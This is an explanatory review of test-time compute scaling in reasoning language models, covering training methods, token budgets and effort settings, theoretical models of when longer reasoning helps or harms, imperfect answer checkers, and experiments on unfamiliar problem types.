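# Test-time compute scaling on problem types unlike the training data

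## What test-time scaling is and what counts as an unfamiliar problem

Test-time scaling means spending more computation on each question a language model answers, to get better answers from the same trained model. This computation is called test-time compute, while training compute is the computation used to build the model beforehand. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each one takes computation to produce. A model that writes ten thousand tokens of working before answering therefore uses far more test-time compute than one that answers at once.

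Interest in test-time scaling grew quickly with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with popularising the idea in 2024; DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1 and a published training recipe. Most of the early evidence that longer chains help came from mathematics and code, which also dominate the training. It is unclear whether extra thinking helps as much on a chemistry question or a legal puzzle, on calculations far longer than any in the training data, or when the chain of thought is longer than training allowed.

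### How a reasoning model is made

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, from which it picks up facts, languages, programming and a good deal of worked mathematics. They usually then use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example solutions. For a reasoning model, these solutions are long and show the working, and they may be written by people or generated by another model. The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The balance between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning varies widely. Alibaba's Qwen3 went through two stages of each, while Thinking Machines gave its Inkling model relatively little fine-tuning and then more than 30 million reinforcement-learning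 attempts, according to Raschka.

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) uses group relative policy optimisation, a common version of the learning step in RLVR. The model writes eight attempts at one problem. A correct, finished attempt earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it, so a success carries three times the weight of a failure. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

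This procedure does not grade intermediate steps. DeepSeek tried rewarding them when it built R1, found that this did not help, and based the reward on the final answer and its format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, explains that the approach is attractive because, for many tasks, a program can check the final answer even though nobody can easily demonstrate how to reach it.

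Mathematics and code suit RLVR because programs that can check the answers already exist. A symbolic algebra package can compare a model's result with the known one, and unit tests can run its code. These checks are imperfect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may solve a mathematics problem correctly and still miss the reward because it formatted the answer differently, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that wrong code can pass weak tests. The latter also lists formal proofs, factual look-ups and games with a clear winner as candidates for the method. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that RLVR does not apply where no program can verify the output objectively. Companies do train on open-ended work by other means. Moonshot, for instance, used learned reward models and comparisons between pairs of answers for parts of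 Kimi K3. Models can therefore be trained on essays and legal advice, but without the easily obtained and fairly reliable signal that mathematics and code provide.

### Ways to spend test-time compute

There are several ways to spend extra computation on a question, and Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, warn against treating them as interchangeable. The simplest is to generate one longer chain of thought, but a model that misreads the problem early has to notice and correct the mistake within that chain. Another is to sample many complete answers independently and choose among them by a vote or with a checker. In search, a program scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. If it drops every branch that leads to the right answer, further computation can't recover that answer. A developer can also divide a task among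 several agents, which are copies of a model working in parallel. The Ultra setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 uses four subagents, mainly to finish sooner, and Raschka expects its scores to be close to those of the single-agent Max setting.

These methods can be combined. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest US high-school students, with one long chain per problem. This rose to 83% with a vote among 64 chains, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000.

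Sampling requires two measures of success: pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each independent sample solves a problem with probability p, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem the model solves one time in five, pass@1 is 20%, pass@5 is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and pass@10 is 89%. If we add a second problem that the model never solves, average pass@1 across the two is 10% and average pass@10 is about 45%. Average pass@k can't exceed 50%, however many samples the model draws.

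Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k samples is right, even if nobody can tell which one. Hariri and colleagues took 80 samples from one Qwen3 reasoning model on each of 120 competition problems. Pass@1 was 75.6% and pass@80 was 91.7%, but a vote among the 80 samples got only 78.3% of the problems right. Choosing the sample with the highest average token probability got 65.8% right, which was worse than taking a single sample. More computation can therefore lower accuracy even when the right answer is among the samples.

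The single longer chain is the main subject of what follows, and the other methods come in only where they help to interpret it.

### Budgets, caps and effort settings

The length of a chain depends on how much the model tends to write and on the limits developers set. A token budget is the largest number of tokens a model may write for one answer. The training cap is the token budget used while training the model to reason. Developers set a cap mainly to save money, since the cost of training can grow with the square of the length, and they often set it below the length the model would otherwise use. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with caps of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Before that training, the model reached the limit on 95% of its AIME attempts with a budget of 8,000 tokens, and on only 7% with a budget of 64,000.

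An attempt that hits the limit normally has no answer and scores zero. Budget forcing avoids this by making the model answer when the budget runs out. The experimenter keeps the working so far, adds the marker that ends the thinking phase and a cue for the answer, and lets the model write a short reply. Budget forcing can also lengthen the reasoning. To do this, the experimenter deletes the end marker and the answer, adds the word "Wait", and lets the model continue. On graduate-level science questions with a 4,000-token budget, Zavidnyi and colleagues raised the untrained model's accuracy by 56 percentage points by forcing it to answer. A very low score at a small budget may therefore mean only that the limit interrupted the model before it could state what it had already worked out.

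Users of commercial models more often encounter an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which the model receives as an instruction in the prompt. The model learns to follow this instruction in training. In Inkling's reinforcement learning, for example, Thinking Machines penalized every token the model wrote, and made the penalty larger when the prompt asked for low effort. Unlike a token budget, which forces the model to stop, an effort setting only loosely influences how much it writes. *Thinking effort*, Thinking Machines' guide to Inkling's effort setting, cautions that a larger value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response on any given sample.

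### The shape of a scaling curve

A test-time scaling curve plots accuracy against test-time compute for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Hariri and colleagues write it as G(B), the score at budget B averaged over the tasks and the randomness of sampling. They add that the definition does not require the curve to rise.

The chart that made test-time scaling famous, which OpenAI published with o1 in September 2024, plots AIME accuracy against compute and shows accuracy rising steadily. Its horizontal axis is logarithmic, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* calls very unusual for a chart. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* describes the relationship as log-linear, meaning that compute has to grow exponentially for accuracy to grow linearly. Accuracy is roughly a + b × log₁₀(compute), where b is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase in compute.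 If b is 10, going from 30% to 60% takes a thousand times the compute. The line must eventually flatten, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

A more recent example is Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran the model at all five of its effort settings on an index that combines many evaluations. From the lowest setting to the highest, the number of tokens written rose elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million, and the index score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest added only one point but raised the cost per task by 38%. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests models on puzzles designed to be new to them, also notes in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases.

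A published benchmark score is usually one point on a curve of score against test-time compute, and the tester picks that point by setting the compute budget. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that raising the usual compute caps on agents changed the models' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve.

### Three departures from training

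Researchers call a test in-distribution when its problems come from the same kind of data as the training set, and out-of-distribution when they come from a different kind. The second label is too broad to show how a test differs from training, so it helps to group problems into families. A family is a set of problems that the same skills or procedure can solve, such as finding greatest common divisors. A test can differ from training by using a new family, by using longer or harder problems from a known family, or by allowing more compute per problem.

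A problem can be unfamiliar because it belongs to a new family. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes a model whose reinforcement learning used mathematics prompts with almost no programming. Its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, still rose by 24.4 points from 58.5%. The model had certainly seen plenty of code in pretraining, so programming was new only to the reasoning stage of its training. The same is true of nearly every subject described as unfamiliar, so here the word means only that the subject was new to that stage.

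Some problems are unfamiliar because they are longer or harder than those in the training data. A model trained to find greatest common divisors of four-digit numbers may be given forty-digit ones. The procedure is the same but takes many more steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Zavidnyi and colleagues changed the difficulty as well as the length by training a model on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and testing it on the harder AIME.

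A larger token budget can make the length of a reasoning chain unfamiliar even when the problems are ordinary. For example, a model trained under an 8,000-token cap might be allowed to write 64,000 tokens at test time. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) uses "compute extrapolation" to mean that accuracy keeps improving beyond the amounts of compute used in training.

A test can differ from training in more than one way. If a model trained on GSM8K is tested on the AIME with 64,000 tokens, both the problem difficulty and the token budget are greater than in training. If the model failed, researchers could not tell from the score alone which change caused the failure. Identifying how a test differs from training is even harder with commercial models, because outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

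### Level and slope

A model can also do worse on unfamiliar problems in two senses. Its scores can be lower, which by itself shows a gap in skill or knowledge, or scaling can fail to transfer, which means that extra thinking leaves scores flat or lowers them where it would raise them on familiar problems. Suppose a model scores 60% on mathematics with a small budget and 80% with a large one, and 35% and 55% on geology. The geology scores are 25 points lower, but the larger budget adds 20 points in both subjects, so scaling has transferred. If the geology scores were instead 50% and 50%, or 50% and 45%, the model would do better at the small budget, but scaling would have failed to transfer.

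The AIME results of Zavidnyi and colleagues show how loosely level and slope can be related. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3.5-4B solved at different token budgets, before the extra training and after two versions of it, both capped at 8,000 tokens.

| Model | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra RLVR | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
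| After RLVR on competition mathematics | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| After RLVR on GSM8K | 2.8 | 20.7 | 52.7 | 70.6 | about 72 |

Training on competition mathematics appears to raise accuracy more than fivefold when the model is tested at 8,000 tokens, but to lower it by 22 points at 64,000. The curves crossed in all 18 of the repeated runs on competition mathematics, across three different models, though with only 60 problems each figure is uncertain by up to about 11 points either way. The GSM8K row is more surprising. That model was trained on much easier problems than those in the test, yet it gained some 50 points between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens and ended a little below the untrained model.

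OpenAI's figures for o1 show a similar difference between subjects. With one sample per question, o1 scored about the same on the AIME (74.4%) as on GPQA Diamond (77.3%), a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Voting among 64 samples raised the AIME score by 8.9 points and the GPQA Diamond score by 0.7, but lowered the score on the biology questions by 0.8. Voting removes errors that vary from sample to sample but keeps an error the model makes most of the time, which may be what happened in biology. Longer chains of thought may behave differently from voting.

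The slope of a test-time scaling curve is informative only when the problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports on a model that had to work out the rules of games designed to be unfamiliar, without instructions. In one harness (the software that connects a model to the games), its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In another, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning between moves, scores ranged only from 98.0% to 98.6% because there was little room to improve. The curve would be equally flat, but at zero, if the problems were so hard that the model never solved any. In the first harness, the maximum-effort run also cost less than the low-effort run (about $26,000 versus $38,000), so the same results plotted against dollars would slope downward.

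## Theory of when extra reasoning steps help or harm

Extra reasoning can improve an answer in at least two ways. A model can correct a rough answer a little at every step, or it can try one candidate after another until one works. Theorists have built a small mathematical model of each process. In both, steps that help on one family of problems can be almost useless on another, and with gradual correction they can also make the answer worse.

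### Reasoning as repeated correction

*Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) analyses the first process on linear regression, in which a model has to recover hidden weights from examples. For instance, if every flat in a town costs a fixed amount per square metre plus a fixed amount per room, you can work out both amounts from the size, room count and price of a few flats. In the paper, each prompt contains n examples with d features each, and each example's label is the weighted sum of its features, w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The weights are new in every prompt, so the model can't memorise them and has to learn a procedure for finding them.

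If flats in the town vary greatly in size but hardly in number of rooms, the examples contain a lot of information about the price per square metre and little about the price per room. Javanmard and colleagues treat each independent direction of variation in the features as a skill, and the variance in that direction as the skill's strength. A list of directions and strengths then defines a family of problems.

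The learner is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism that language models use to combine information across a prompt. In training it has to produce the weights in one pass, without a chain of thought. Javanmard and colleagues proved that, with unlimited training prompts and a suitable starting point, training converges to a layer whose behaviour depends on one matrix:

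Γ = (1 + 1/n) Λ + (tr(Λ)/n) I

Here Λ is the covariance matrix of the training features, which holds the strength of every skill; tr(Λ) is the sum of those strengths; and I is the identity matrix. When training prompts are long, the terms divided by n are close to zero, so Γ is nearly equal to Λ.

At test time the layer runs repeatedly. It starts from an estimate of zero, adds a new estimate to the prompt, and then runs again on the longer prompt. The successive estimates are its chain of thought. Each pass performs the update

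new estimate = old estimate − Γ⁻¹ Σ̂ (old estimate − w)

where Σ̂ is the covariance matrix of the features in the test prompt. The layer doesn't know w, but it can compute Σ̂ (old estimate − w) from the examples, by multiplying each example's features by the error in its predicted label and averaging the results. This quantity is the gradient of the prediction error. Newton's method would divide it by the curvature of the test problem, Σ̂, and reach the right answer in one jump. The layer divides by Γ instead, which reflects the training problems, so the paper calls the procedure a pseudo-Newton method.

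Subtracting w from both sides of the update shows that each pass multiplies the remaining error by I − Γ⁻¹Σ̂. Now suppose that the test prompt has many examples and that the skills lie along the same directions in training and at test. Each direction then evolves separately. If skill i has strength s_i at test and g_i in training, its expected squared error after k steps is

(1 − s_i/g_i)^(2k)

Every direction starts with an error of 1, because the paper draws the weights with variance 1, so the total error starts at d.

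### When a step overshoots

The outcome depends on the ratio s/g. At a ratio of 1, a single step removes the whole error. Near 0, the steps go in the right direction but are too short. At a ratio of 0.1, for example, it takes 22 steps to remove 99% of the squared error. Between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the answer but still ends closer to it than it started. Above 2, each step overshoots so far that it ends further away, and the error grows with every step.

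A ratio above 2 means the skill is more than twice as strong in the test problems as in training. The layer learned to make large corrections in that direction because the training signal was weak, and those corrections are far too big when the test signal is strong.

If a test family has two equally strong skills, (0.5, 0.5), the total error starts at 2. With training strengths of (0.6, 0.4), the ratios are 0.83 and 1.25, and the error falls to 0.09 after one step and 0.005 after two. With training strengths of (0.8, 0.2), the ratios are 0.63 and 2.5, and the error rises to 2.4 after one step and 5.1 after two. The first skill converges in both cases, but in the second case the other skill's error grows by a factor of 2.25 at every step and soon makes up nearly all of the total.

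Harm can also appear late. Suppose a family needs ten skills, nine with a ratio of 0.5 and one with a ratio of 2.1. The total error falls from 10 to 3.5, 2.0 and 1.9 over the first three steps, as the nine well-trained skills improve. It then rises, and after 13 steps it is above its starting value. A test of only the first three steps would miss this later harm.

When the training and test families are the same, extra steps reliably help in this model, but how quickly they help depends on the family. Javanmard and colleagues define the hardness H of a family as the sum of its strengths divided by the smallest one. Two equal skills have a hardness of 2, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 have a hardness of 10. For long test prompts, the error after k steps is at most about

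d × (1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

Harder families therefore need longer chains to reach the same accuracy. Under the formula, test-time compute can also replace some of the information in training. At a hardness of 10, four steps with about eight examples per training prompt give the same bound as two steps with twenty.

### Checks on trained transformers

Javanmard and colleagues tested these predictions on regression problems with ten features, using the one-layer model and a small GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. The GPT-2 model has the nonlinear components that the theory omits. It started from random weights and used a chain of thought in both training and testing. When training and test problems came from the same family, error fell in both models as the chain grew longer, and more steps compensated for shorter training prompts.

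For the unfamiliar family, the researchers trained both models on skills of unequal strength, with the i-th skill's strength proportional to 1/i, and tested them on ten equal skills. They rescaled the test features to match the overall size of the training features. Longer chains now raised the error in both models. The formula for very long prompts would give the four weakest of the ten skills ratios above 2. It is only a rough guide here because the experiment's prompts had 10 to 40 examples. At that length, the term tr(Λ)/n lowers the ratios, while chance variation among the test examples raises some of them.

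Longer training prompts reduced the error in the matched test but increased it in the mismatched one. The term tr(Λ)/n in the definition of Γ may explain this. It adds the same amount to every direction, which keeps the layer from making very large corrections where training was weak, but this protection disappears as n grows. In the example with training strengths (0.8, 0.2), the weaker skill has a ratio below 2 as long as the training prompts have fewer than 24 examples.

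These checks support the theory on regression problems. The same paper also reports fine-tuning a language model on greatest common divisors or polynomial roots, a more direct test of whether the theory applies to reasoning in words.

### Which training problems to choose

If mismatched strengths cause the harm, a developer who knows the target family can choose training problems to match it. Javanmard and colleagues considered how often the developer should use each of many available families. When prompts are long compared with the number of features, Γ is close to the average of the families' covariance matrices, weighted by how often each family is used. The developer should therefore choose the weights that bring this average as close as possible to the target's covariance matrix.

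The paper therefore recommends training problems that are diverse, relevant and hard. A diverse set includes every skill the target needs, and a relevant one puts little weight on skills the target doesn't need. Hard problems matter when the target is hard, because some of its skills are then weak, and an average of families in which every skill is strong can't reproduce a weak one.

Training on a single hard family is not enough. Suppose the target is again (0.5, 0.5) and the developer has two families, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each with a hardness of 10. Training on either one alone gives the weaker skill a ratio of 5, and the squared error in that skill grows sixteenfold at each step. An equal mixture matches the target exactly.

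The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated families, 50 of each of four types that differed in hardness and number of skills. The target was a hard family with 1,000 skills. The method gave the most weight to hard families with many skills, and with those weights the error fell as the chain grew. The error rose with chain length when only easy families were used. It also rose when all families had equal weight, even though half were hard, so including hard problems without choosing their proportions did not prevent the harm.

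The advice to prefer hard problems may not apply to every kind of training. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) extends the regression model to a layer that is pretrained and then trained further. For supervised fine-tuning on worked steps, the best data were a small set of examples that the pretrained layer found hard, because these changed its behaviour only where it was weak. A larger set could interfere with what it already did well. When training scored only the final answer, a large set of moderately difficult examples worked best. The paper uses this final-answer training to represent reinforcement learning, but it leaves out the sampling of attempts, which is central to RLVR.

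### Limited training data and limited information

The original theory assumes unlimited training problems. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) removed this assumption and found that long chains can do harm even when training and test problems come from the same family. A layer trained on too few problems learns a slightly wrong update. Applying this update once may still help, but repeating it many times amplifies the error.

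The effect of extra reasoning steps depends on whether the number of training problems exceeds a sharp threshold. Above the threshold, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Below it, the error first falls and then grows, and the best stopping point moves later as the amount of training approaches the threshold. On this account, better training lengthens the range over which extra thinking is useful. For 50 unknown weights and noise-free labels, their formula gives a threshold of about 175 training problems with 100 examples per prompt, and about 100 problems with 150 examples per prompt.

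When the prompt has fewer examples than there are unknown weights, extra steps are harmless if training was sufficient, but the error levels off above zero because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine them. With half as many examples as unknowns, at least half of the starting error remains however long the chain is. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same broad patterns in a trained model with ordinary softmax attention, although its error fell more gradually than the theory predicts.

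In these models the layer learns to answer in one pass and reasons in steps only at test time. Reasoning models, by contrast, are trained on long chains. *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a layer trained to imitate worked solutions of K steps each. If a prompt has more examples than unknowns, the layer learns the exact procedure once the number of training problems times K − 1 exceeds the number of unknowns. For 50 unknowns, 51 two-step solutions or six eleven-step solutions are enough. The layer can then continue correctly for many more steps than any training solution contained, which is the regression version of compute extrapolation.

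With less training, errors can build up in two ways. The layer may add the same information at every pass without accounting for what its estimate already includes, so the squared error grows with the square of the number of steps. Or it may learn a wrong correction that magnifies existing errors, so the squared error grows exponentially. When prompts are short, adding worked solutions can move the layer from the first failure to the second before it learns the right procedure. Both a linear and a softmax model showed this temporary deterioration in experiments with 32 unknowns and 24 examples per prompt. A developer who tests a model partway through could therefore find that more training has made long chains worse.

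### Repeated guessing

The second process is repeated guessing, not gradual correction. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a model that makes up to k guesses within a single chain of thought. Each guess independently fails with probability p. The model always recognises a right answer and stops there. The chance that all k guesses fail is p^k, which gives the p^k model its name.

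The model's chance of success is therefore 1 − p^k, the same as pass@k for k independent samples. Training can raise this chance by making each guess better, which lowers p, or by teaching the model to continue for longer, which raises k. Only the second makes the model better at using a larger budget.

Setlur and colleagues simulated training with 100 possible guesses and an option to give up. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes failed attempts less likely, which also makes the model less likely to give up. The average chain grew from 15 guesses to 45 and shortened only after the model had learned which guess was right. When the researchers removed the penalty for failed attempts and kept only the reward for successes, neither chain length nor reward increased.

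All of this requires the model to recognise a right answer. Setlur and colleagues call the difference between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to produce them the verification-generation gap. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a way to make 49 from 4, 6 and 25 may take several tries, but checking that 25 + 4 × 6 = 49 is easy. The product of two long numbers is harder to check, because without a calculator the obvious method is to multiply them again. Small models that Setlur and colleagues trained on Countdown kept improving as they reasoned well past the length cap used in training, while those trained on multiplication hardly improved unless they had first learned to check their work.

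The gap depends on the subject and on what the model has learned. A factual question such as the year of a treaty requires little calculation, so a model that doesn't know the answer may not recognise it either. Earlier work found no gap for a Qwen model on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a gap in controlled experiments with invented facts, but only when exposure to those facts in training fell within a certain range. An unfamiliar subject can therefore lack the gap because its answers are inherently hard to check or because the model hasn't learned enough to check them.

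### Imperfect checkers

The p^k model assumes perfect checking. To see what happens without it, suppose that a guess is right with probability q (which is 1 − p in the notation above), and that the checker accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. The model submits the first guess that its checker accepts, and fails if it accepts none. A guess is both right and accepted with probability a = tq, and the checker accepts a guess of either kind with probability b = tq + f(1 − q). Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved a formula for choosing among independently sampled answers that also fits this case. After N guesses, the chance of submitting a right answer is

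(a/b) × (1 − (1 − b)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, which doesn't depend on N. The second is the chance that the checker has accepted an answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. More retries therefore can't raise accuracy above the first factor.

Suppose each guess is right with probability 0.1 and the checker accepts 90% of right answers. The table gives the percentage of problems the model answers correctly.

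| Wrong answers accepted | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 20 guesses | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 37 | 80 | 91 |
| 10% | 9 | 31 | 49 | 50 |
| 40% | 9 | 19 | 20 | 20 |

Accuracy is the same in all three cases at one guess but differs widely by twenty. With the worst checker, it barely rises after five guesses and levels off at 20%. That is twice the accuracy of a single guess, so even this checker is useful, but only for the first few retries.

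The ceiling also falls when problems become harder, even if the checker is just as good. With a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, reducing the chance of a right guess from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the ceiling from 50% to 8%. At 0.01, wrong answers outnumber right ones by 99 to 1, so most answers that pass the check are wrong.

In practice the checker usually gets worse too. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. The models were less likely to recognise right answers on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect than weaker models'.

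Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of ceiling in programming. They let models resubmit code until it passed the ordinary HumanEval tests, then ran a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models more often produced wrong code that passed the first set. Some could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited retries. The researchers also calculated that when wrong code carries a penalty, the best number of attempts is often below ten, and sometimes zero for weak models, because further tries mostly find wrong code that passes the tests.

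Checking the same answer repeatedly is an unreliable remedy. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If most judges accept a wrong answer, a majority vote accepts it more reliably than a single judge. Voting lowers the ceiling on accuracy whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

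### What the two models leave out

The regression model describes a learner that applies the same update at every step and never stops on its own. Its answers are lists of numbers whose error can grow without limit, while most benchmark answers are simply right or wrong, so accuracy can't fall below zero. Researchers therefore can't look for the ratio of 2 as a threshold in a language model, and nobody has a way to measure the "strength" of a skill such as legal interpretation in the model's training data. The mechanism may still carry over to language models. A habit that suited the training problems would produce an error, and each repetition would enlarge it.

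The p^k model treats guesses as independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attempts are neither. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, succeeded on an average of 27% of its attempts at the MATH problems that Iyengar analysed. If every problem were equally difficult, ten independent attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Guesses within one chain may depend on each other even more, since the model can repeat an early misreading or learn from a failed attempt. The p^k model also doesn't account for further thinking making an answer worse, as happens when a model finds the right answer and then abandons it.

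### Patterns to expect on an unfamiliar family

Falling accuracy is the clearest sign of the first mechanism. If an unfamiliar type of problem relies on skills the model learned poorly in training, accuracy may decline from the start, or rise for a while and then decline. Repeated guessing, even with a poor checker, should never lower accuracy as long as the checker's behaviour stays the same.

Improvement can be slow for more than one reason. In the regression model, it is slow when the needed skills are much weaker at test than in training, which makes every correction too small. In the p^k model, it is slow when right guesses are rare but the model can recognise them. With perfect checking, a model whose guesses are right 10% of the time needs seven guesses to solve half of the problems, while one whose guesses are right 1% of the time needs 69. Over a narrow range of budgets, the model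 that is right 1% of the time would seem not to benefit from thinking.

An early plateau can come from a poor checker or from missing information. With a poor checker, the model continues to generate right answers among its guesses but submits wrong ones. If the information is missing, as in the regression prompts with too few examples, the model doesn't generate right answers however long it reasons. A better checker would help only in the first case.

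Good checking could also limit the harm from repeated correction. In the regression problem, a model can test any estimate by using it to predict the labels in the prompt. If it kept whichever estimate predicted them best, the growing error in the (0.8, 0.2) example would not affect its answer, and the falling curve would become flat. The attention layer in the theory instead always returns its latest estimate.

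## Experiments on small synthetic tasks

In experiments on artificial tasks, researchers can generate every training example themselves. They then know exactly which operations, combinations and lengths a model has seen, and can build test problems that differ from the training data in one chosen respect. Tests of released models on puzzles of growing size also raise the difficulty step by step, but researchers do not know what those models were trained on. The artificial experiments are less realistic, since the problems are letter strings, grid maps and logic formulas, and many of the models are tiny.

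Most of these experiments change only the test problems and let the model write as many steps as it has learned to write. They show whether a chain of thought still works on unfamiliar problems, but not what happens when the same model uses more compute on the same problem. Researchers can study that more directly with looped transformers, which rerun the same layers a chosen number of times.

### New combinations of known operations

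Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built an environment called DataAlchemy, in which every problem has a string of letters and a list of operations. One operation, rotation, moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPL becomes PPLA. If the problem is to rotate APPL and then shift it, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY as its chain of thought and then the answer, CCYN.

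Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on some pairs of operations, then tested them on both those pairs and new ones. The models got the whole reasoning chain right 100% of the time on pairs they had seen in training, but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of familiar operations, such as rotating twice. When a pair included a new operation, they got 0% right. This pattern held for models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

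In the rotate-twice test, the models wrote the correct intermediate string every time and then shifted it when they should have rotated it again. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were coincidences, from strings such as ANAN, for which rotation and shift give the same result. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property. In another test, models that had learned only to rotate and then shift answered every shift-then-rotate problem correctly but wrote the wrong intermediate string. They rotated first, as they had learned to do, and still got the right answer because the two operations give the same result in either order.

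Two operations allow only four ordered pairs, and the models had trained on the other three before the rotate-twice test. Every training example that began with a rotation continued with a shift, so a model could ignore the second instruction, always shift after a rotation, and make no mistakes in training. The experiment shows that the models learned this shortcut, but not whether they would have learned it from more varied training data. Zhao and colleagues also added a third operation, which reverses the string. Accuracy on new combinations stayed below 10%, but each of those training sets still contained only two operations.

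The length tests have a similar weakness, because training on a single length doesn't reward a model for tracking length. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters until their working matched the training length. After the researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with exactly two operations, both scored 100% on two operations and 0% on one. Performance on new lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text differently, so that it gave models a range of lengths.

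Fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015% of examples came from an unseen combination was enough for the models to handle that combination well. Zhao and colleagues take this as further evidence that models need to have seen something similar. But so few examples can't cover the hundreds of thousands of possible strings, so the models must have learned a general rule from them. Their earlier failure looks more like inferring the wrong rule from ambiguous training data than being unable to follow rules.

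### What the distance between training and test can explain

Zhao and colleagues also support their conclusion with a theorem. With high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × distance + sampling error

Here B is the largest loss a model can incur on one problem, and the distance is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. At a distance of one half, the middle term already equals B, so the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most its maximum. For a loss between 0 and B, a tighter version of the argument would replace 2B with B and stay informative until the distance reached 1. The tighter version would not help here, because the distance is always 1 when none of the test problems could have appeared in training.

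An upper bound also can't show that a model must fail, because it only limits how bad the performance can be, and a model may do far better. Zhao and colleagues offer a second theorem, in which the chance of success falls exponentially as a problem becomes more novel. Its proof assumes that each new letter, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, so the exponential fall comes from the assumption.

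In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a similar task. Their Atom-Task uses strings of six Greek letters and five operations: reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, doubling each letter, removing consecutive duplicates, and moving the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, on short chains of operations and tested it on longer ones. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

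| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three-step chains | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100 | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| Three- and five-step problems, answers only | 51 | 27 | 12 | 6 |

Liang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to DataAlchemy's combination test. They removed one operation from all the multi-step training examples, so the model practised it only on its own. On nine-step problems, the model scored between 67%, when the removed operation was doubling, and 87%, when it was reversal. If the test problems used the five operations equally often, about 13% of them would not contain the removed operation, which is too few to account for these scores.

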